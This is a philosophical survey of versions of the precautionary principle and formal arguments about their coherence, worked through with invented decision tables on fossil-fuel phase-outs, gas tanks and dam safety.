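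Without the requirement of a guaranteed minimum, maximin can count against precaution. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5, the worst result of treating the lake is a loss of 17, since it may die anyway. The worst result of doing nothing is a loss of 12, so maximin favors leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret favors treatment, because treating the lake falls short of the best available result by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7. Hansson accepts maximin's result as the precautionary one. Gardiner's version would not apply, because no option guarantees that the lake survives.

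In the planner's table, maximin without conditions recommends the fast phase-out, since a loss of 80 is smaller than a loss of 100. Gardiner's version doesn't, because a famine is not an acceptable minimum. It doesn't recommend the slow phase-out either, so the planner avoids the contradiction but has no guidance on which to choose.

Henry Shue, who uses similar reasoning in climate ethics, would probably reject the famine column. He thinks rich countries can help poor ones move straight to renewable energy, which would make an ambitious policy's consequences acceptable for everyone. Steigleder and colleagues reply that nobody knows in enough detail what a working decarbonized global energy system would look like. They cite estimates that fossil fuels deliver 500 to 10,000 watts per square meter and solar power only 5 to 20. These figures show that solar power needs a lot of space, but not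 that a fast phase-out would cause a famine. The disagreement is factual, and the planner has to take a side before she can use Gardiner's principle, which is awkward for a principle meant for decisions under uncertainty.

Steigleder and colleagues also doubt that any single actor faces the choice in the table. A poor country cannot know how much rich countries will cut their emissions. The safest way for it to prepare for a warmer world may be to get richer quickly, and its own coal may be the cheapest fuel for that. A government that chose coal for this reason could be acting responsibly, but the result would be catastrophic if every poor country did the same.

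The condition that probabilities be unknown also causes problems. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) pointed out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had assigned probabilities to its main predictions, such as a 90–99% chance of higher maximum temperatures in the 21st century. He concluded that global warming was a matter of risk, in the economist's sense, rather than uncertainty. If so, maximin doesn't apply to those predictions. It might apply to threshold effects, such as a shutdown of the ocean currents that warm the North Atlantic, where the estimates were much less reliable.

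Perhaps the condition that probabilities be unknown should be dropped. Gardiner's everyday example of precaution is buying insurance, and people insure their houses even though insurers know quite well how often houses burn down. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. Risk-avoidance means giving more attention to worse scenarios even when their probabilities are clear.

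### Whether the rule covers only easy cases

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions avoid incoherence but make the principle trivial, because they make the decision easy. This objection can be tested by removing the famine column from the table. The fast phase-out then loses 1 point whatever happens, while the slow one may lose 100, and Gardiner's conditions could plausibly hold. But minimax regret and expected value now favor the fast phase-out too. Its largest regret is 1, compared with 99 for the slow phase-out, and its expected value is higher as long as the climate catastrophe is more than 1% likely. This threshold is lower the less people care about what they give up for a precaution, and Gardiner already excludes unrealistic threats.

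Steel is mostly right, but a threat might be credible and still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming true. At that probability, the slow phase-out would have an expected loss of 0.1 points, compared with 1 point for the fast one. Expected value would therefore favor the slow phase-out, while Gardiner's rule could still favor the fast one.

How far the rule departs from expected value depends on what it means to care little about further gains. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. On that reading, the rule would disagree with expected value quite often. It would also come close to lexical priority, a ranking in which any reduction in the chance of catastrophe outweighs every other gain. Lexical priority is a much more controversial commitment than buying insurance.

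Gardiner can reply that he was looking for the core of the principle, the cases in which nearly everyone agrees that precaution is right, and that one would expect the principle to agree with other rules there. He can also borrow Steel's defense of the weak version of the principle, that people often violate rules that look trivial. Both replies seem fair, but neither helps the planner once the famine column is restored.

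### Sunstein on worst cases

Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle paralyzes regulators, but he defends a narrow version. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) recommends precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible, on three grounds. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Second, politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of a precaution come now and the benefits come in the distant future. Third, risk, where probabilities are known, differs from uncertainty, where they are not.

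Cost-benefit analysis can accommodate the first two concerns. A one-in-a-thousand chance that 100 million people die has the same expected toll as 100,000 certain deaths, and an analyst who overlooks it has done the calculation badly. The concern about politicians closely resembles Steel's explanation of why governments delay. Only the point about unknown probabilities is a reason to use a different rule.

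Sunstein's later work is mainly about that point. In *Maximin* (2020), he considers the rule generally a bad idea for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. He acknowledges that conventional cost-benefit analysis may then recommend eliminating them anyway, so maximin adds little. The book *Averting Catastrophe* goes further. According to the publisher's summary, it argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein insists that unknown probabilities are a real problem, contrary to a standard view in economics, and that they may arise in decisions about artificial intelligence. He calls maximin tempting in such cases but says the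 issues are unresolved.

Suppose the planner trusts estimates of 1% for the climate catastrophe and 5% for the famine. The fast phase-out has an expected loss of about 5 points and the slow one an expected loss of 1, so she should go slowly. If she then decides that the estimates are worthless, under maximin she should go fast. The answer under Sunstein's approach therefore reverses, even though she has learned nothing new in favor of the fast phase-out. The reversal seems hard to justify if her estimates were poor but not baseless.

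She could also give more weight to worst cases without ignoring everything else, an option that *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* defends. If she tripled the weight of each option's worst outcome, the fast phase-out would score a loss of about 13 and the slow one a loss of 3. She would still choose the slow phase-out unless she cared almost exclusively about the worst case.

Nuclear power is a real case in which both using a technology and abandoning it could lead to catastrophe. America's *In Harm's Way* (2005), a critical review, accuses Sunstein of contradicting himself about it. If nuclear risks are tiny, the reviewer argues, the industry doesn't need the Price-Anderson Act, which limits its liability for accidents. If they are catastrophic, he can't promote both nuclear energy and a principle against catastrophes. This argument is too hasty, because an accident can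 be both very unlikely and catastrophic. Sunstein could also reply that giving up nuclear power may increase coal burning and thus the risk of climate catastrophe. But then his principle counts against abandoning reactors as well as against running them, and he needs another way to compare the two dangers.

### Several principles instead of one

Hartzell-Nichols, who prefers many narrow precautionary principles to a single one, has written a principle specifically for catastrophes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its eight conditions spell out what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know before they act, and what makes a precaution appropriate. Users of the accompanying decision-making framework should draw on all available information, assess the likelihood of harm under different scenarios, list every available precaution and how well it would work, and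 name the people responsible for carrying it out. Hartzell-Nichols uses both to guide climate policy in *A Climate of Risk* (2017).

Both dangers in the table could meet the conditions of such a principle. The result then depends on its criteria for appropriate precautions. If they exclude any precaution that threatens another catastrophe, the planner cannot choose the fast phase-out, but the principle still requires some action against warming. She should at least look for more options, as Steel's consistency requirement would also have required. For example, she might close coal plants quickly and let fertilizer factories use natural gas until a substitute exists. If the worst outcome of this plan were a loss of 5 points, the principle could recommend it without contradiction.

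Steel's objection that something must unite such principles is weakest for treaties, because a treaty can state which principle it adopts. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, also denies that the principles need a common formula. It describes precautionary practices in navigation and argues that no single decision rule captures them and no scale ranks them by strength. A captain may slow down in fog, keep well clear of a reef and carry lifeboats, and it would be odd to ask which of these precautions is the strongest.

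Pluralists face a harder problem when two of their principles conflict. One principle might call for nuclear power to avert a climate catastrophe, while another, written for long-lived waste, forbids it. A list of principles doesn't settle which should prevail. Steel's unified account may not do better, because his consistency requirement tests a precaution only against the version of the principle that justifies it. A version with a different safety target might prohibit the same precaution.

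### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose the tightest limit on the kind of harm that counts. They reserve the principle for harm that is systemic (it spreads through a connected system instead of staying local) and could end in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. They hold that nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of ruin unless science is nearly certain that it is safe, and that its proponents bear the burden of proof. For other harms, they accept that people may balance precaution against other considerations. For example, they think there was a good precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive, but they don't treat that case as decisive.

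One argument Taleb and colleagues make is that even a small risk of ruin will eventually lead to ruin if it is taken repeatedly, because a gambler who loses his whole fortune cannot return to the game. If the chance of ruin is 1 in 10,000 each round, he has a 63% chance of ruin after 10,000 rounds and over 99% after 50,000. They add that anyone who finds one such risk reasonable must also find the next one reasonable.

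That last step is doubtful. Someone can accept one risk and refuse the next because she has already taken enough. The result also holds only if the risks don't shrink too fast. If each round were half as dangerous as the one before, the total chance of ruin would stay below 2 in 10,000 however long the gambler played. The argument is therefore a good reason to limit a long series of risks but a much weaker reason to reject any particular one.

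They also argue that harm should count for as long as it lasts. Because ruin lasts forever, they treat it as infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Neither catastrophe in the planner's table would end humanity, so the principle leaves her to ordinary risk management. But suppose both could. Each option would then have an infinite expected harm, even if one had a 5% chance of causing extinction and the other a one-in-a-million chance. The calculation gives her no reason to prefer the smaller chance, which is plainly the better choice. Taleb and colleagues advise changing the options so that ruin is no longer possible, which is good advice if she can do it.

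The limits are also looser than the talk of extinction suggests. Taleb and colleagues think scientists can tell whether a risk is systemic from how connected the system is, without knowing exactly what would go wrong. They conclude that governments should severely restrict genetically modified crops, but they consider the possible harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited. Yet they also list monoculture, the growing of a single crop over large areas, among the human activities in which one extreme event can dominate the total harm. Conventional farmers practice monoculture too, so a ban on modified crops would not rid agriculture of systemic risk, and it isn't clear how the principle would choose between two kinds of farming that both carry it.

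### How weak the evidence may be

All of these rules depend heavily on which columns belong in the table. If the evidence for the famine is too weak to count, that column is dropped and Gardiner's rule recommends the fast phase-out. If the evidence for the climate threshold is too weak, the planner has no catastrophe to avoid by phasing out quickly. Gardiner asks for "realistic" outcomes and Shue has an "anti-paranoia requirement", but these labels don't determine whether a disputed outcome should count.

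Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a plausible version of the principle must specify when the evidence makes a harmful event a real possibility. He recommends the principle for decisions that involve real possibilities of substantial harm and are epistemically opaque, meaning that people know too little to rely on probabilities. He doesn't claim that it is the better rule when the situation is transparent.

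The ocean currents in Gardiner's 2004 survey show what evidence for a real possibility might look like. The currents depend on salty water sinking in the North Atlantic, which an influx of fresh water can disrupt. About 12,700 years ago they slowed down, and temperatures in the region fell by around 5°C within a decade. When Gardiner wrote, most models predicted that the currents would weaken during the 21st century, some predicted a complete shutdown at levels of warming that overlapped with official projections, and nobody knew the threshold for a shutdown. A known mechanism, a precedent and a few supporting models seem enough to make a shutdown a real possibility, even if nobody could estimate its probability. No such evidence supports Manson's suggestion that any precaution might, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe.

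Hopster also responds to a challenge from Adam Carter and Martin Peterson, which he calls the aggregation puzzle. The planner must judge overall whether the evidence meets the threshold, but her evidence may conflict. In the ocean case, the precedent is evidence of danger, but in the official assessment, a complete shutdown was unlikely before 2100. She could turn all the evidence into probabilities and combine them, but then she might as well calculate expected values. Hopster answers by appealing to the relation between real possibilities and evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim. This could work if she can tell that the support exceeds some minimum without being able to say by how much.

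Some philosophers of climate science would welcome the emphasis on possibilities. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), Katzav defends describing uncertain climate outcomes as possibilities instead of assigning them probabilities, and argues that recent improvements in probabilistic methods don't remove the need for this.

The same threshold has to apply to the side effects of a precaution. The famine in the table has a clear mechanism, since fertilizer production depends on natural gas. A planner who accepts a mechanism and some supporting models as enough evidence for the danger to ocean currents may have to accept similar evidence for the famine. If the evidence for the two dangers is about equally good, no threshold can exclude one and keep the other.

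## Proofs that a precautionary rule conflicts with rational choice

Sunstein's argument depends on the side effects of precautions. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, tried to show that the principle fails even when precautions have no side effects. He listed conditions that any reasonable decision rule ought to satisfy, proved two theorems, and concluded from them that no version of the principle satisfies all the conditions.

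Peterson shows that the principle conflicts with other conditions. As Boyer-Kassem (2017) points out in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Peterson does not show that it contradicts itself or gives contradictory advice about different risks, so "incoherent" is a slightly misleading word for the result. A defender can always escape the conflict by giving up one of the other conditions, and what matters is which one she gives up and how much she loses by it.

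In Peterson's framework, an act leads to one outcome in each possible state of the world. He calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to warrant precaution, though the boundary may be vague. The framework doesn't require numerical probabilities, only comparisons of likelihood. The numbers below only make the arguments easier to follow.

### Swapping two disasters

Write X ≻ Y if act X is better than act Y, X ∼ Y if they are equally good, and X ≿ Y if X is at least as good as Y. Let L(X) stand for how likely X is to lead to a fatal outcome. The first theorem uses four conditions:

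- *Precaution*: if one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, the other act is better, and if both are equally likely to do so, they are equally good. If L(X) > L(Y), then Y ≻ X. If L(X) = L(Y), then X ∼ Y.
- *Covariance*: other things being equal, a bad outcome should be less likely. Suppose outcome x is better than outcome y, and act X is more likely to produce y than x. Let X′ be the same act with x and y swapped. Then X′ ≻ X.
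- *Dominance*: an act whose outcome is at least as good in every state is not worse. If X(s) ≿ Y(s) for every state s, then it is not the case that Y ≻ X.
- *Complete ordering*: anyone can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive. Either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, and if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.

Suppose a chemical plant has to choose between two tanks for a toxic gas. The only dangers are an earthquake and a flood, which never happen together.

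| | Earthquake (7%) | Flood (3%) | Neither (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank A | 10,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths | No deaths |
| Tank B | 1,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths | No deaths |

1. Either tank has a 10% chance of a fatal outcome. By the precaution condition, A ∼ B.
2. Tank B has the same outcomes as tank A, except that the two disasters have changed places. With tank A, the worse disaster is the more likely one. By covariance, B ≻ A.

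The two results contradict each other, and covariance is clearly right, since tank A causes 730 deaths on average and tank B 370. The derivation doesn't use dominance or complete ordering, although Peterson included both. Stewart (2025), whose version of covariance appears above, proved in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the theorem holds without them.

However, step 1 relies entirely on the second half of the precaution condition, the clause about ties. Without that clause, the rule does not rank the two tanks, so a regulator can follow covariance, and the four conditions are consistent. For example, someone could rank acts by their total chance of a fatal outcome and break ties by the average outcome. This ranking would be complete and transitive, and it would satisfy covariance, dominance and the first half of the precaution condition.

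A defender has no obvious need for the clause. The Rio and Wingspread texts concern what to do about a threat, not how to rank two equally threatening acts. The clause is also implausible, because it makes two vaccines equally good if they carry the same small chance of a fatal outcome, even when one protects twice as many people. This example also shows that treating all fatal outcomes as equally bad would not save the clause, because swapping two harmless outcomes creates the same conflict. Stewart concedes in a footnote that a defender may want to appeal to other considerations in such cases.

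Without the clause, the rule is consistent but not good. It ranks a 9.9% chance of 10,000 deaths as better than a 10% chance of 1,000 deaths, because the ranking depends only on how likely a fatal outcome is, not on how bad it is. A sensible defender would compare likelihoods only when the fatal outcomes are about equally bad. Peterson's second theorem concerns a rule with this restriction.

### Paying for danger with ordinary gains

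The second theorem uses a weaker precaution condition, which has no clause about ties. Of two acts, the one less likely to lead to a fatal outcome is better, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Stefánsson (2018) writes in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that Peterson thought no advocate of the principle could reasonably reject this condition, and that Steel accepts that his own account implies it.

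Peterson replaces covariance with what he calls the Archimedean condition, under which ordinary gains can exactly offset some increase in the chance of catastrophe. Let p be a fatal outcome and let a and b be ordinary outcomes, with a better than b. For a suitable act X, there is an act X′ such that X ∼ X′, where X′ is more likely than X to lead to p and also more likely to lead to a rather than b.

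Boyer-Kassem illustrates the condition with numbers adapted from Steel. The top row lists the possible results, and only −10 counts as fatal here.

| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer act | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |
| Riskier act | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The riskier act has a ten-percentage-point higher chance of the fatal result than the safer act, and also a ten-point higher chance of the best result. Both acts have an average result of zero, so someone who judges by averages would consider them equally good. But if a ten-point increase in the chance of the fatal result is large enough, the precaution condition conflicts with this judgment by favoring the safer act.

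Because this rule doesn't cover ties, a defender can't avoid the conflict as she did before. She now has to decide whether ordinary benefits can ever justify a substantial rise in the chance of catastrophe. That question is about values, and it is much closer to what advocates and critics of precaution argue about.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections and Peterson's reply

Boyer-Kassem objected that the theorems assume a known list of possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when nobody has such a list. For example, chlorofluorocarbons turned out to damage the ozone layer, and mad cow disease turned out to cause a fatal disease in people. Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that he assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows. He needs only a ranking of likelihood and desirability that someone with more information could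 make. Boyer-Kassem later accepted this for likelihoods, but not for desirability.

The objection is weaker than it looks. A chemist in 1930 could not have listed ozone loss among the effects of new refrigerants, but an if-then version of the principle would not have applied to ozone loss either, because its knowledge condition requires some link between the activity and the harm. Unknown outcomes are a problem for almost any decision rule, and Stefánsson observes that nobody has yet formulated a precise rule for dealing with them, precautionary or not.

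Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson has misstated the principle. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a team can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. To add some numbers, suppose that one method kills the team in a single situation, which has a 10% chance of occurring, while the other kills it in five situations, each with a chance of about 4%. The second method is about twice as dangerous, with a total risk of about 20%. But Peterson's formal rule compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each method, 10% against 4%, so it recommends the second. Merging the five situations into one reverses the recommendation.

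Peterson replied that the merged description is better and that some traditional decision rules also depend on how people describe the problem. In his rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem asks why it is better, and what to do if the five situations differ, for instance in how many people die. Stefánsson answers more convincingly by applying the rule only to acts with a single fatal outcome each, where this problem does not arise, and deriving a contradiction there. Any general precautionary rule that implies this restricted one leads to the same contradiction. So Boyer-Kassem found a real flaw in Peterson's wording, but correcting it does not save the principle.

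Boyer-Kassem's most important objection concerns the Archimedean condition. He argues that the reason for separating fatal outcomes from the rest is that even enormous benefits don't make up for them, and that anyone who accepts this has already rejected the condition. Peterson acknowledged that the intuition behind the condition conflicts with the precautionary principle. Boyer-Kassem replied that a defender of the principle is then inconsistent only with something she never believed. On his reading, Peterson has shown where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, which is useful to know but not an argument against precaution.

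He seems right about that, but rejecting the condition has a drawback. If no ordinary benefit can ever offset any appreciable rise in the chance of catastrophe, a government could not accept a slightly higher chance of catastrophe even to end world poverty. Most defenders don't want to go that far, and Steel notes that they often dismiss absolutist readings of the principle as unfair. So they need a position that allows some trades and rules out others.

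### Small steps toward catastrophe

Steel's less drastic reason to reject the Archimedean condition is that it requires too much precision. A person may only be able to sort outcomes into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and to grade the evidence just as roughly. She then cannot determine what increase in the credibility of a catastrophe would exactly balance a better chance of an excellent outcome.

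Stefánsson answers this by weakening the condition. He requires only that ordinary gains can *at least* offset some increase in the chance of catastrophe, which a person can judge without exact measurements. The weaker condition also allows for many cases of incommensurable values. Suppose freedom and pleasure each have a scale from 1 to 10, and no amount of one is exactly as good as any amount of the other. A life with 10 units of pleasure and 2 of freedom may still be at least as good as one with 2 units of pleasure and 3 of freedom.

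With this weaker condition, the second theorem needs only transitivity and the precaution condition. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and a difference of five percentage points is large enough for the precaution condition to apply.

1. A government lets a dangerous but useful industry expand in five stages. Each stage raises the chance of catastrophe by one point and makes people so much better off that the result is at least as good as before.
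2. By transitivity, the last stage is at least as good as the starting point.
3. The chance of catastrophe is now 15%, five points more than at the start. By the precaution condition, the starting point is better.

Step 3 contradicts step 2. Giving up transitivity would avoid the contradiction but expose the government to a money pump, in which it might pay a little for each expansion, pay again to undo all five, and end up where it started with less money.

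A defender might instead hold that the acceptable increases shrink at each stage. If each had to be half the size of the last, any number of stages would add less than two points in total. But Stefánsson's condition, at least as he states it informally, concerns increases that are not negligible, which seems to give every step a minimum size. He also assumes that the chance of catastrophe can be raised enough to trigger the precaution condition. He considers this assumption harmless, but says it would be worth examining whether a defender could reject it.

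The assumption in step 1 also needs some support. Stefánsson writes that most people endorse research on artificial intelligence, even though they know scholars have warned of catastrophic risks, because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses. This is evidence that people make such trades, but not that they are right to. Some of them may not believe the warnings. Still, anyone who thinks that no benefit could justify even a one-point increase has accepted something close to absolutism.

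### Permitted one by one, forbidden together

The five-stage argument works because the rule ignores small differences. A defender could instead set a fixed limit on the chance of a catastrophe. If two options risk equally bad catastrophes and only one option's chance is above the limit, the other option is better. The government would then have to stop expanding the industry once the chance reached the limit, and the rule would no longer contradict transitivity. Stefánsson shows that a defender can accept this rule while rejecting Peterson's supposedly undeniable one, since neither implies the other.

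The fixed limit conflicts with a different condition, which Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. If one option is at least as good as another in each of its parts, it should be at least as good overall. The condition applies only when the parts don't affect each other. On any given evening, a person may prefer having a few drinks to having none, but still prefer never drinking to drinking every evening. These preferences are not irrational, because the harm builds up.

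In his main example, 20 farm chemicals each have an independent 0.1% chance of wiping out a region's pollinating insects, and the limit is 1%. Without any of the chemicals, the chance is one in a million.

1. Each chemical on its own stays well below the limit and raises harvests enough that approving it is at least as good as refusing it.
2. By sub-alternative dominance, approving all 20 is at least as good as refusing all 20.
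3. Together they have a chance of about 2% of wiping out the insects. This is above the limit, so refusing all 20 is better.

The chemicals don't interact, so this conflict differs from the one about drinking. It also arises for the rule that ignores small differences, since 20 small differences can add up to a large one. Stefánsson admits that violating this condition may not be irrational. His objection is the practical one that a regulator couldn't safely judge each chemical when a farmer applied to use it, but would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever propose.

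This is a real drawback, but Stefánsson may overstate it. The regulator could keep a running total. The first ten chemicals would bring it to just under 1%, and she would refuse the eleventh, even though it is no more dangerous than the first. That is unfair to the eleventh applicant, but workable. She could also limit each chemical to a small share of the total, much as radiation protection limits a person's total dose and sets lower limits for individual sources. She would need a rough idea of how many applications to expect, but not a complete list. A precautionary rule applied only to single products, by contrast, would permit all 20 without anyone noticing the total.

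### Without full comparisons

Boyer-Kassem had doubted that Peterson could extend his theorems to incomparable values. Peterson had sketched one way to do it, using the principle that if two acts are incomparable and a person may choose one, she may also choose the other. He admitted that this was controversial, and Stewart gives a case in which it fails. Suppose a valley could become a park, a reservoir or a mixture of the two. People who value nature most rank the park first, the mixture second and the reservoir last, while people who value water supply most rank them in the reverse order. If the acceptable options are those that at least one ranking puts first, the park and the reservoir are acceptable. The mixture is incomparable with the park, since the rankings disagree about which is better, but neither ranking puts the mixture first, so it isn't acceptable.

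Stewart therefore extends the theorems without Peterson's suggestion. He replaces the ranking of acts with a choice function, which picks the acceptable options from any set. Two acts may both be acceptable because they are equally good or because they are incomparable. He also replaces the complete ranking of likelihoods with a set of probability estimates. An earthquake counts as at least as likely as a flood only if it is at least as likely on every estimate in the set. When the estimates disagree, the two are incomparable.

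The two gas tanks still produce a conflict in this framework. Both fail in the same situations, so they are equally likely to lead to a fatal outcome whatever the probabilities are. Covariance requires only that an earthquake be more likely than a flood. Stewart's version of the precaution condition makes both tanks acceptable, while his version of covariance makes only tank B acceptable. But the argument still depends on the clause about ties, so a defender can avoid it as easily as before.

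His extension of the second theorem replaces the Archimedean condition with the very weak assumption that at least one pair of acts fits the following description. Both acts have the same possible outcomes, none of which is negligibly unlikely and exactly one of which is catastrophic. The second act is sufficiently more likely than the first to lead to the catastrophe, but it is still acceptable. This immediately contradicts the precaution condition, which makes the second act unacceptable.

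Stewart regards the weakness of this assumption as an advantage, because it makes the assumption harder to deny. But the assumption amounts to the claim that the precautionary rule has at least one exception, so it unsurprisingly conflicts with a rule that has none. The theorem is more useful for showing that a defender who wants to permit even one such trade has to change the rule, and can't keep it by pointing out that some values are incommensurable or that some probabilities are unknown.

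Stewart suggests combining precaution with trade-offs by applying them in two stages. Suppose a factory has between a 1% and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that counts as a loss of 100 points. A filter would remove nine-tenths of the danger at a loss of 4 points, while closing the factory would remove all of it at a loss of 12 points.

| | Expected loss if the chance is 1% | Expected loss if the chance is 10% |
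|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 |
| Install the filter | 4.1 | 5 |
| Close the factory | 12 | 12 |

In the first stage, the regulator drops every option that isn't best at any probability in the range. Doing nothing is best at 1% and the filter is best at 10%, but closure is never best, so she drops it. In the second stage, she chooses the remaining option whose highest expected loss is smallest, which is the filter. Paul Bartha and co-authors including Steel reverse the order and put avoiding catastrophe first, which would favor closing the factory.

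The two-stage rule gives a sensible answer here, but it may not be precautionary enough for many defenders of the precautionary principle. The regulator is cautious only when choosing among options already permitted on ordinary expected-value grounds. If scientists agreed that the chance was exactly 1%, she would do nothing, however catastrophic the outcome. Stewart also mentions the worry that a very large gain in safety should sometimes justify an option that the first stage excludes.

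### Which versions the proofs reach

The proofs apply most directly to rules that rank acts by how likely they are to lead to catastrophe. They apply less easily to Gardiner's core principle, which uses maximin and so ignores likelihoods. Unrestricted maximin would treat the two gas tanks as equally good, since either could kill 10,000 people, and so would conflict with covariance. Gardiner's principle avoids this conflict by applying to fewer decisions. Its conditions exclude the gas tank case because neither tank guarantees an acceptable minimum. Stefánsson's results also don't cover complete ignorance, in which nobody can even roughly compare likelihoods.

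Steel's if-then rule is more vulnerable to these proofs because he wants it to apply even in some cases where people know the probabilities. Stefánsson reports that Steel takes the results to show which standard principles a defender must reject. That answer is consistent, but Steel must then explain how he can reject even the weak Archimedean condition without becoming an absolutist. The chemicals raise a separate problem, because his consistency test doesn't show whether many activities that each fall below the rule's threshold are dangerous together. He could deal with this by applying the rule to the whole set of chemicals as well as to each one.

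The proofs don't apply to readings of the principle that aren't rules for choosing between acts. Some philosophers treat it as advice about how to frame a decision, and others as a rule about what to believe. Peterson himself thought it might still guide beliefs. The proofs also don't apply to Steel's meta-precautionary principle, because it doesn't rank the two gas tanks and so can't conflict with covariance.

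A regulator who accepts the meta-precautionary principle still needs a decision rule, and the proofs may apply to the one she picks. Stewart's two-stage rule seems permissible because it selects an option however widely the probability estimates differ, so uncertainty can't prevent a decision. If so, she could follow Steel's requirement about rules and still accept some trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary gains.

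## Ranking the avoidance of catastrophe above all other goods

Steel's account did not give the regulator a complete rule for choosing between options. In 2021 the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed one under which no ordinary gain, however large, can justify any increase in the chance of catastrophe. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha 2023) extends the rule to cases with several possible catastrophes.

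The rule is "lexical", meaning it works like alphabetical order. A dictionary puts "azure" before "baby" because of their first letters, and later letters matter only when the first letters are the same. Similarly, the option with the lower chance of catastrophe ranks higher, and everything else matters only when both options have the same chance.

### Two utilities in strict order

Standard decision theory gives every outcome one number, its utility. Bartha and DesRoches give it two, which Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, describes as follows:

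- u₁ is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it isn't.
- u₂ is an ordinary utility function, which covers the usual costs and benefits.

The planner averages each number over the possible states of the world, s₁ to sₙ, and weights each state by its probability if she chooses the option in question. For an option A:

EU₁(A) = Σ p(sᵢ | A) × u₁(A, sᵢ)

EU₂(A) = Σ p(sᵢ | A) × u₂(A, sᵢ)

EU₁(A) is minus the probability that A leads to a catastrophe, because each state in which it does contributes minus its probability and every other state contributes zero. She should choose B over A if EU₁(B) is higher than EU₁(A), or if these are equal and EU₂(B) is higher than EU₂(A). So she minimizes the probability of catastrophe and uses ordinary utility to break ties.

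In a hypothetical example, an old dam stands above a city, and its collapse would be a catastrophe. The owners can keep the reservoir full, which provides a lot of power and irrigation, or lower the water level.

| | Chance of collapse | EU₁ | EU₂ (apart from the collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir full | 1% | −0.010 | 500 |
| Lower the water | 0.9% | −0.009 | 20 |

The lexical rule requires them to lower the water. Someone who measured every outcome on one scale would agree only if the collapse were at least 480,000 points bad, because she would be giving up 480 points to remove a tenth of a percentage point of risk. If lowering the water reduced the risk only from 1% to 0.999%, the rule would still require it, but she would agree only if the collapse were at least 48 million points bad.

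This behavior violates an axiom of standard decision theory called continuity. If someone prefers C to B and B to A, continuity requires some gamble between C and A that she finds exactly as good as B. Let A be the collapse of the dam, B an ordinary year, and C an ordinary year with some extra income. Under the lexical rule, a gamble with any chance of A is worse than B. A gamble with no chance of A is just C, which is better than B, so no gamble between C and A is exactly as good as B.

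The model keeps the other standard axioms. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that this is a coherent way to decide, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates his theorem. Suppose a person can compare any two gambles, her preferences are transitive, and mixing both gambles with the same third one never changes which she prefers. Then she maximizes expected utility even if she violates continuity, but her utilities are lists of numbers, which she compares entry by entry, starting with the first.

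With AI safety in mind, Shakerinava and colleagues derive a two-part utility from a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. In their illustration, an artificial agent faces a 10% chance of an unsafe result when it moves on from some positions. The best policy gives up a high reward for a safer route from one position, but takes the route with more reward from another, where both routes are equally safe.

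Keeping a single scale and making catastrophes infinitely bad would bring back the defect in Taleb and colleagues' treatment of ruin. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) gives the example of a doctor with three medicines that would all cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. If death is infinitely bad, the theory permits her to give any of them. With two utilities, the medicines get −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so she should give the last one.

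### When the precaution could also cause a catastrophe

Gardiner's version of maximin did not settle the planner's choice between a fast and a slow phase-out of fossil fuels, and a ban on possible catastrophes ruled out both options. Suppose she now has the following estimates, again invented. As before, at most one of the two dangers is real, so she can add their chances.

| | Climate catastrophe | Famine | Total | EU₁ |
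|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow phase-out | 6% | 0% | 6% | −0.06 |
| Fast phase-out | 1% | 3% | 4% | −0.04 |

The fast phase-out adds a risk of famine but reduces climate risk by more, so the rule recommends it. If the chance of famine were 6%, the total chance of catastrophe would be 7%, and she should go slowly.

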